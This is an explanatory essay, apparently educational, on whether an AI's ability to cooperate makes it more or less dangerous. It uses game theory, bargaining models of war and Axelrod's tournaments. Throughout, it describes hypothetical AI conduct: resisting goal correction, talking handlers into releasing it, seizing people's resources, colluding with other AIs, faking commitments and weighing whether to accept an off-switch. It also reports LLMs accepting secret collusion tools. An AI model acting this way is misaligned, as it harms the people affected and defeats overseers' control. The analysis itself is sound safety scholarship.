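# Does the ability to cooperate make an AI more or less dangerous than a lone optimiser?

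## What is a lone optimiser, and what does cooperation add?

Much of AI safety research concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it affects. The classic picture of AI danger is a lone optimiser, a single, very capable system that pursues its goal by its own action. It treats all other agents, human or machine, as obstacles, tools or background, never as partners.

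### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known lone optimiser is imaginary. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence (a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to correct the mistake, because a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival. It could kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere.

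Persuasion is on that list, so a lone optimiser can be socially skilled. Bostrom considered a machine that runs on an isolated computer, can communicate only through text, and talks its handlers into releasing it. Such a machine understands people well enough to persuade them, but it still uses them as tools, since they get nothing from the exchange that would make them glad to have taken part.

Now suppose that the same machine, with the same intelligence and the same sole goal of making paperclips, can also make and keep agreements. It can buy steel from a mining company instead of seizing the mine, and the company can count on being paid. It can promise a government to stay out of some territory in return for electricity. It can also agree with another AI, whose goal is to make staples, to divide the world's iron between them and leave none for people. Each of these deals is cooperation,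 meaning joint action that leaves every participant better off than acting separately, whatever its effect on outsiders. The ability to cooperate gives the machine new ways to pursue the same goal, and whether people benefit depends on which deals it makes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Keeping an agreement is often harder than recognising that it would be worth having. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this difficulty in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried the game on a couple of colleagues in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. In the story, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or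 testify (defect). The payoff matrix below lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in either case, and B can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game requires only that the payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0).

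Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If one player switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting, the first player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection while the other keeps cooperating rises from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can therefore leave every player worse off than another outcome would, as it does here, where each player gets 1 instead of 3.

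The payoffs in the four cells add up to 6, 5, 5 and 2, so the players' choices change how much there is to share. Interactions of this kind are positive-sum. Teaching material from the Cultural Evolution Society explains why in symbols. A cooperator gives up c and the other player gains b, which is larger than c. Two cooperators therefore end up with b − c each, and two defectors with nothing. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or in dividing a pile of steel that neither side can enlarge or waste.

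Two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating. If people and a misaligned AI were in one, the AI's skill at making agreements would not help people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that such games are rare. When two players have two options each and rank the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. That count is little evidence of which game people and a powerful AI would actually be in, and the further view that pure conflict is also rare in the real world is a judgement. Less comfortingly, the paper also points out that once there is a third player, two of the three will usually have a reason to cooperate, even if only to beat the third.

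Many people who meet the prisoner's dilemma feel that they would cooperate. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies that they are not really playing it. They care a little about the other prisoner, so the numbers in the table are not their true payoffs. His own version puts a paperclip maximiser on the other side. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that can also be made into paperclips. Humanity and the machine must produce it together. They have never met before and never will again, and each has one chance to grab more than its share, which destroys some of the supply. The outcomes are as follows:

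| | Machine cooperates | Machine grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity grabs | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Few people would give up a billion lives so that a machine can have two paperclips, and the machine cares as little about the lives as people do about the paperclips. Yet each side would rather they both cooperate than both grab what they can. Neither can appeal to the other's conscience, so a deal will hold only if something changes what each side gains by breaking it.

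The theory of repeated games studies how the prospect of meeting again can make cooperation worthwhile. A binding promise can also do this. Suppose the machine can commit itself to cooperate if, and only if, humanity does. Humanity then saves 2 billion lives by cooperating or 1 billion by defecting, so it cooperates. The machine gets two paperclips instead of one, without any change in its values. Dafoe and colleagues describe this kind of conditional commitment as a way out of the dilemma. But the promise works only if the machine can bind itself and humanity can verify that it has done so.

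### Capability, disposition and choice of partner

When someone calls an AI "cooperative", they may mean that it is able to cooperate, that it is inclined to, or that it cooperates with them in particular. An AI can have some of these properties without the others, so anyone who argues that an AI is safe because it is cooperative needs to say which of them they are relying on.

Cooperative capability is the ability to reach and keep agreements. Dafoe and colleagues divide it into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems. Most of these skills are just as useful for other purposes. An AI that understands what somebody needs can offer a fair trade or exploit a weakness, and an AI that can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat.

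Cooperative disposition is the inclination to use the capability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses it separately from capability. The paper mentions that concern for future rewards and a dislike of unequal outcomes have improved cooperation among simulated agents, while vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking encourage conflict. A skilled negotiator that breaks its word whenever it would benefit has the capability but not the disposition. A well-meaning AI still lacks part of the capability if nobody can check its promises.

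Researchers have started to measure the inclination to cooperate by itself. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, secret tools for colluding in competitive games. It recorded whether the models accepted the tools and, separately, what they did with them. The models could acknowledge that a tool was unfair and still take it. How often they accepted depended partly on how the offer described the tool, which makes their inclination a weak basis for trust. More willingness to cooperate is also not always better. In one test scenario from *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), an agent manages advertising campaigns and can share tools, data or slots with partner teams. It can go wrong by refusing to coordinate or by yielding too much to a partner's campaign.

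An AI could cooperate with people, other AIs, or copies of itself, and an agreement between machines may harm people. Collusion is cooperation at the expense of other agents, or of the people the colluding agents are meant to serve. Two pricing programs that keep prices high without their owners' knowledge are cooperating successfully, but their customers would be better off if the programs couldn't cooperate.

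Software is easy to duplicate, and Bostrom put the cost of an additional copy, apart from the hardware, at close to zero. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would face no dilemma among themselves and would only have to coordinate, since each would value a paperclip regardless of which copy made it. Copies that each want a high score for themselves do face the dilemma, but some decision theorists think they should cooperate even in a single round. If A expects its copy, B, to make the same choice, it can expect only mutual cooperation, worth 3, or mutual defection, worth 1. Hammond and colleagues note that Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Critics object that A's choice does not cause B's, so A would still gain by defecting. Whoever is right, AIs that reasoned this way could find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, whose choices do not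 mirror theirs.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same analysis of conflict to one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents and a union of different AIs. He holds that the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game. That is reasonable if the AIs already act as one side, but he doesn't address whether they could form a side, which depends on how well they cooperate.

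### What "dangerous" means

The most serious danger is that an AI kills people or permanently takes control of the future from them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines an extreme version, an existential catastrophe in which AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and so destroy its long-term potential. It also marks a lower threshold on the way there, where AI systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. People could recover from a loss of that size, so it makes sense to assess the likelihood of catastrophe separately from the severity of lesser harms. For example, an AI that trades with people could be less likely to kill them but more likely to join a cartel that overcharges them.

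An AI will deliberately cause such harm only if it wants to and is able to. It can want to without malice, as the paperclip maximiser does if harming people would lead to more paperclips than leaving them alone. It may also have reasons that many other AIs would share, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Carlsmith treats ability and motive separately. His argument starts from systems that can plan, understand what power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It then needs a further premise, that those systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. Goldstein points out that AI systems much weaker than humans would pose little risk even if their goals conflicted with ours.

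The chance of deliberate harm is the chance that the AI tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Cooperation may lower the first chance and raise the second. An AI that profits from trading with people has a reason not to attack them, but an AI that can recruit allies can do things it could never do alone. Carlsmith counts cooperation among the abilities that have given humans, collectively, the power to transform the world, and there is no obvious reason it would do less for machines.

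Whether cooperation makes an AI more dangerous depends on how much it lowers the probability of an attack and how much it raises the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lone optimiser would attack people with a probability of 0.8 and succeed with a probability of 0.1, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.08. If cooperation lowers the probability of an attack to 0.2 but raises the probability of success to 0.5, the chance of a successful attack rises slightly to 0.10, although the AI is only a quarter as likely to try. If cooperation instead lowers the probability of an attack to 0.1, the chance is 0.05, and the cooperative AI is safer than the lone optimiser. The choice of partner can also change the AI's motive, since an AI that gets everything it needs from other AIs has less reason to keep trading with people.

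Two opposed claims about AI danger depend on these quantities. The first is that the danger comes from powerful agents with conflicting goals competing for the same scarce resources, a competition people stand to lose. The second is that agents with different goals can cooperate for the long term, as people do, so an AI that pursues its goals through others may be safer than one that acts alone. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even a purely acquisitive superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything.

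## Does the danger come from competition for scarce resources?

The argument that competition for resources makes AI dangerous has four steps:

1. More resources, such as energy, matter, money and computing power, help an agent achieve almost any goal.
2. Resources are finite, so agents cannot all have as much as they could use.
3. People already own or depend on resources that an AI could use.
4. A sufficiently capable AI will therefore take those resources from people.

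The conclusion follows only if taking resources is also the AI's best way to get what it wants. Someone who needs bread usually buys it, even when stealing is possible. The argument needs a reason why an AI would act differently.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) set out an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He expected advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", his word for tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted, including a drive to acquire resources. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and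 rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

According to Omohundro, such systems will be motivated to get what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade comes first on that list, and we can't tell from the robot's goal of playing chess which method it will choose. He also expects these systems to look for better ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy. The usable amount could therefore grow even if the total is finite.

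*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI could always have a use for more resources, even if it had nobody to impress and so lacked the human motive of accumulating wealth for status. Once self-replicating spacecraft exist, launching a single one could be enough to colonise much of the observable universe, so even resources of marginal value would be worth collecting. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to build stronger defences around it. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

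These examples assume that resources are easy to acquire. Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to use its resources to get more if it lacks the necessary technology or if its competitors are about as powerful as it is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But the idea may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring. Resources would plausibly be useful to most AIs, but that alone is a poor guide to what a particular AI will do.

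### When an AI would trade and when it would seize

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) conclude that a rational agent will trade and cooperate only while it gains more that way than by taking resources by force or other means. As an inequality, the AI seizes the resources if

pV − C > T

Here p is the probability that the seizure succeeds, V is the value of what the AI would gain if it did, C is the expected loss from trying (including damage, punishment and retaliation), and T is the value of continuing to trade.

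Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100 and T is 40. An AI that has a 50% chance of success and expects to lose 20 in the attempt would get 50 − 20 = 30 from seizure, which is less than 40, so it trades. If its chance of success rises to 90% and its expected loss falls to 5, seizure is worth 85, and the AI seizes even though its goal hasn't changed. If the AI instead builds machines that do everything it used to pay people for, and the value of trade, T, drops to 10, even the weaker AI has reason to seize.

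An AI's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would get it more digits, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares support their conclusion with a mathematical model of a universe divided into regions. In each region, the agent can take actions that use up resources, produce them, or both. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up these values, and chooses the plan with the highest total among those its resources allow. People live in one of the regions, and the agent assigns the same value to every final state of that region.

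Suppose the agent can act in the people's region in a way that recovers all the resources it used and yields some extra, as solar panels can eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the people's region. This holds even if the agent cares about that region, as long as what it could lose there matters less to it than what it stands to gain elsewhere.

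In a toy example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about the region where people live, and the regions it does care about start with enough 0s for it to work on, it burns every bit in the people's region except perhaps one. If it does care about the people's region, it still burns bits there or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 remains, which is still bad for people who need a particular mixture of 0s and 1s.

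Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer critics who expect powerful AIs to be peaceful. Tipler thinks resources are so abundant that such agents would leave people alone. But in the model, an agent that can have both the asteroid belt and the Earth will take both, unless taking the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so there is a lot to gain. Hall and Waser point out that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree, but only for machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

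The theorems apply to an agent that finds the best plan for a fixed goal and knows the results of its actions. Real AI systems have neither perfect foresight nor unlimited time to plan, and it is an open question how closely training makes them resemble such an agent. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad is sceptical about what these and similar theorems establish. A limitation that matters more for cooperation is that people appear in the model only as part of the state of a region, so they cannot bargain. Real people who saw an attack coming could offer the AI better terms, which would raise T.

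### Does competition select for selfish AIs?

Hendrycks (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Companies and militaries compete with each other, so they adopt the AIs that work best and copy them. If AIs differ, new versions inherit the traits of old ones, and some designs spread more than others, natural selection will shape AIs much as it shapes living things.

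Hendrycks compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The AI with the weaker rule has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help it. Over many generations, which for software could be very short, the AIs that spread would be those that deceive people, seek power and have little regard for human interests. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish. One careful developer could not prevent this by building a safe AI, because less careful developers would build AIs that outcompete it.

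The evolutionary argument does not require any particular AI to want resources, because AIs that fail to win customers and computing power become rarer. Scarcity still matters, because if customers and computing power were unlimited, no design would spread at another's expense. The argument also has to assume that AIs which disregard people do better than AIs which deal with them fairly, which parallels the assumption that taking is better than trading.

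Whether selection favours AIs that take what they can depends on the environment. In Hendrycks's story, one version of the weaker rule allows an AI to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. Higher fines or better detection would remove that AI's advantage, and customers could avoid an AI with a reputation for cheating them. Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as it has in ants, but argues that AI development is not such a case. His remedies include institutions that encourage cooperation, which would make little sense if selection always favoured AIs that take what they can.

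He also claims that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. But altruism means giving something up for somebody else's benefit, which cooperation does not require. Selection against AIs that make sacrifices for people is therefore not selection against AIs that trade with them. It does remove the AIs that would keep treating people well after the AIs had stopped benefiting from it, and people would need those AIs most if machines became much more powerful than humans.

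### Harm without competition

Competition between AIs, or between their developers, could make AI more dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes. But an AI with no rivals could still kill everyone. The only agent in the toy universe of bits faces no opposition and burns the people's region anyway. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also mention an AI that, to cure cancer, covers the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, which would kill people as a side effect. The laboratories and the people need the same land, so there is scarcity, but no more of a contest than when someone steps on an anthill. Goldstein uses the anthill as an example of what his analysis of war leaves out, since it applies only when both sides are strong enough to inflict significant losses on each other.

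Ending the race between AI companies would therefore not remove the danger. Rivals might even restrain a dangerous AI. Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to expand without limit is strongest for an AI without serious opposition, and he acknowledges that nobody fully understands how an AI would behave if it suspected that other powerful AIs existed.

### Why scarcity does not have to lead to war

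Taking resources from people who are strong enough to resist means fighting them. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), calls it the central puzzle about war that wars keep happening even though they are destructive. Fearon argues that an explanation has to show why the two sides fail to find a deal that both would prefer to war. The common answer, that leaders fight when they expect to gain more than they lose, does not show this. A war ends with some division of what the sides fought over, minus what the fighting destroyed. If they had agreed on the same division at the start, they could have shared what the war destroyed as well. This is true however scarce the resources are, as long as fighting is destructive and neither side enjoys it for its own sake.

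*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets out the model behind this argument. Two sides, A and B, want the same resources, whose total value is 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, a fraction d of the resources is lost, and the winner takes the rest. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful deal can give each side what it expects from war and still leave d to share. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.

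Suppose that people and an AI are evenly matched and that a war between them would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the resources by fighting. Avoiding war saves the other 20%, so any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than war. Now suppose that the AI has a 95% chance of winning and that the war would destroy only 1%. The table compares the two cases.

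| | Even match | Much stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 50% | 95% |
| Resources lost in a war | 20% | 1% |
| AI's expected share from fighting | 40% | 94.05% |
| People's expected share from fighting | 40% | 4.95% |
| Most that people can keep in a deal | 60% | 5.95% |

A peaceful deal is possible in both cases, but in the second it is worth little to people. Powell shows that if both sides know the odds and the losses a war would bring, the side that holds the resources always does better by conceding what its opponent expects from war, however much that is, than by fighting. People who started with everything would have to give up at least 94.05% of it. Such a deal is hard to distinguish from extortion, and if people could not live on what was left, it would be no safer than war. The result also assumes that people can do the AI some damage, so it does not cover an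 AI too powerful for them to harm.

In the bargaining model, if seizure is worth more to the AI than trade on current terms, people can offer better terms. The trade-or-seize inequality then determines how much they must offer to avoid an attack. An attack follows only if the two sides cannot agree on terms or cannot trust each other to keep to them.

### Disagreement about who would win

Fearon finds three reasons why rational opponents might fight even though a deal would be better for both. They may have private information about their strength or determination, they may be unable to commit to the deal, or the thing they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

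Private information can make both sides too optimistic. Suppose again that a war would destroy 20% of the resources, but that people and the AI each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the resources by fighting. No deal can give both of them 56%, so there is no bargaining range.

The less a war would destroy, the smaller the disagreement about the chances of winning needed to cause it. If the war would destroy 1% of the resources and the AI puts its chance of winning at 95%, people only have to believe that their chance is 7% instead of 5%. The AI then demands at least 94.05% of the resources and people demand at least 6.93%, which adds up to more than 100%.

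Fearon argues that both sides have a reason to lie about how strong they are, because the side that seems stronger gets a better deal. So neither can trust what the other says about its strength, and a side that really is strong may have to risk a war to prove it.

Goldstein thinks people and AI would be especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning, and there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. The fighting might also be over control of the internet instead of territory. This uncertainty would not cause disagreement if both sides arrived at the same odds, but he expects them to analyse the evidence differently. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

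Bargaining also depends on both sides knowing about the threat, which is an assumption in Fearon's argument. If an AI could profit from sabotage only while nobody suspected it, it could not offer to refrain in return for concessions, because the offer would raise suspicion.

Goldstein recommends addressing these problems with better measurement of what AIs can do, more research on how they work internally, and war games. But more knowledge does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became increasingly certain about Hitler's aims during 1939 and went to war because of what it had learned. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. People who measured an AI's abilities more accurately might likewise learn that it would soon be too strong to resist, which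 would give them a reason to attack it now.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Two sides may fight over something that is hard to split, such as a throne that two princes claim. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three explanations for war, because the side that gives way can receive something else in return, and the two sides can take turns or draw lots.

Powell argues that the real difficulty is commitment. In the even match, tossing a coin for everything gives each side an expected 50%, while a war gives each only 40%, so both should prefer the coin. But whoever loses the toss gets nothing and can still expect 40% from a war, so the loser has reason to fight unless something binds them to the result.

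### Promises that a stronger AI would break

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have a reason to break it. For people and AI, the most worrying version comes from a shift in power.

Suppose people and the AI each have a 50% chance of winning a fight today, so people expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting, but the AI's chance will rise to 90% next year. The AI will then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% from fighting and accept no less, so people can keep at most 28%. The AI could promise now to leave them 45% for good, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise, and people can foresee this. They may therefore do better to attack while the odds are still even.

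The AI could try to compensate people before the shift. Suppose the two sides divide the same amount of resources every year, and the winner of a war permanently keeps whatever is left. The AI can offer people at most 100% of the resources in the first year and 28% in each later year, whereas by fighting at once they can expect 40% every year. Over six years, both options come to 240% of one year's resources. Anyone who looks further ahead than that does better by fighting.

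Peace looks better if it increases total resources. If working with the AI doubled the available resources and a war would prevent this, 28% of the larger total would be worth 56% of today's, which is more than the 40% people can expect from fighting now.

Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the declining side loses less by waiting another year, and the rising side can more easily compensate it for the loss. Goldstein expects AI's power to grow quickly, because more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. People might therefore attack an AI before it became too strong, as Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI that expected such an attack might strike first.

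His historical cases involve states, which usually gain power over years or decades, so they are only a rough guide to how an AI would behave. They also offer some hope, because a rising power that already profits from trade has less reason to demand new terms.

Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI may want to improve itself, and people may want to be able to switch it off. Goldstein notes that letting the AI improve itself a little makes it a little stronger in the next negotiation. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and then has to trust people not to use the switch to extract more concessions. This makes it hard to compromise on the issues that matter most for safety.

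Powell shows that states may also go to war if deterring an enemy indefinitely would take more resources than trying to get rid of it. In the even match, a war destroys 20% of the resources. If people and the AI each had to use 12% of the resources to guard against the other for as long as the peace lasted, peace would use up 24%, and both could do better by fighting.

### Limiting a war and preventing one

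If war did break out, it might be unusually hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total war. A side that wages total war against an opponent who shows restraint gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Mutual restraint and mutual total war are both Nash equilibria, so each side needs to know what the other will do.

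People have often limited wars by relying on dividing lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Each side also has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities, so a war between humans and an AI would lack many of the usual limits on escalation.

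Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and limiting how fast they improve. He also proposes giving them property and contract rights, an idea he developed with Peter Salib, so that both sides would have more to lose from war. Another suggestion is to build AIs with very different designs, which would find it harder to join forces. That might make them less dangerous, but it could also mean that nobody could sign a peace agreement for all of them.

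AIs may also be able to commit themselves in ways that people cannot. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to change its own goals could adopt the goal of keeping its agreements and let others verify the change. In the example of the shift in power, the AI could then permanently guarantee people 45%, and neither side would have a reason to fight. But an AI that expects to be able to take 72% next year has a strong incentive to fake such a change.

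## When is cooperation between self-interested agents stable?

An agent that cares only about its own goal may still keep a promise that nobody can enforce, if it expects to deal with the same partner again. Breaking the promise brings an immediate gain, but the partner can then refuse to cooperate in future. Cooperation is stable when the loss from that refusal outweighs the gain.

### How much the future has to matter

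Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there is a next round. If the players are perfectly patient but each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is 0.9. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).

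Suppose B cooperates until A defects and then defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If A always cooperates, it gets 3/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, because its best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. That is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

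δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If both players use grim trigger and δ is at least 0.5, neither gains by changing strategy, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed this out soon after the game was devised. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and Nash described the strategy in his comments on the experiment.

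Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly, so it requires more patience to sustain cooperation. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, A can defect once, accept one round of punishment and then return to mutual cooperation. A gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of 3 in each from steady cooperation. Steady cooperation is at least as good for A only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ must be at least 2/3.

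### Why a known last round destroys cooperation

Suppose both players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round, so two perfectly rational players defect from the start.

People rarely play long games this way, and usually cooperate until the last few rounds. One explanation is that they are unsure how the other will play. If A thinks there is some chance that B plays tit-for-tat, A may do best to cooperate until near the end, even if B is as calculating as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it may seem unfortunate to trace our cooperation to gaps in our knowledge or ability. If this explanation is right, an AI that could predict people very accurately might find it harder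 to cooperate with them in a relationship with a known end.

Cooperation can unravel even without a fixed last round if both sides can work out a date after which the future will matter too little to deter defection. If people and an AI both knew that the AI would have no use for people after 2040, each would expect defection then. Each would therefore have less reason to cooperate in 2039, and so on back to the present. But this argument requires both sides to know the date, and to know that the other knows it. Uncertainty about when an AI would stop needing people could keep cooperation going for longer.

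### Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so a player cannot work out from the theory what to do against a stranger. To find out what works, Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, invited researchers, mainly experts in game theory, to submit computer programs to a tournament. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the most total points won.

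Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which came first. It averaged 504 points per match, where constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600 and constant mutual defection 200. Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, in which the 62 entrants knew the earlier results but not how long the matches would be (Axelrod 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*).

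Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it is "nice" (never the first to defect), retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is easy to understand. Nice programs took the top eight places in the first tournament. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won by reaching high joint scores with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. This suggests that a self-interested agent can do well without beating anyone, provided it meets enough partners willing to cooperate.

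Later researchers found that tit-for-tat's victories depended a lot on the design of the tournaments. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Rapoport (a different one), Seale and Colman took the scores from the first tournament and divided the programs into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going on to a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the finals, and the program that had come second in the original tournament won 30%.

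Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code running again and repeated Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. The mix of programs favoured it because they cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and many entrants had designed theirs to work well with tit-for-tat.

Knight and colleagues then added the old entries to a modern library, for a total of 272 strategies. The best of the old entries finished 16th, and it was not tit-for-tat. Computers had trained 11 of the top 16 strategies, using methods such as simulated evolution. These strategies cooperated with other strong strategies but appeared to exploit weaker ones. AIs that learn to cooperate in a similar way may cooperate only with partners who can retaliate.

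How strategies rank depends on the tournament conditions. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the conditions tested.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident, but real agents make mistakes and misread each other, and tit-for-tat performs badly when they do. The table compares tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift after A defects by accident in the first round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.

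| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Both play win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defects by mistake, B cooperates | A defects by mistake, B cooperates |
| 2 | A cooperates, B defects | Both defect |
| 3 | A defects, B cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 4 | A cooperates, B defects | Both cooperate |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other until another mistake interrupts them. If both sometimes make mistakes, however rarely, their average payoff in a long game approaches 2.25, the same as if they had moved at random. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a mistake in two rounds, but a player who always defects can exploit it every second round.

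Another remedy is to forgive some defections at random, but too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. A single defection gains the defector 2. If the victim retaliates, the defector gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. If the victim forgives with probability q, the defector's expected loss is 3(1 − q), which offsets the gain of 2 only if q is at most 1/3. A patient player can therefore safely forgive up to a third of all defections.

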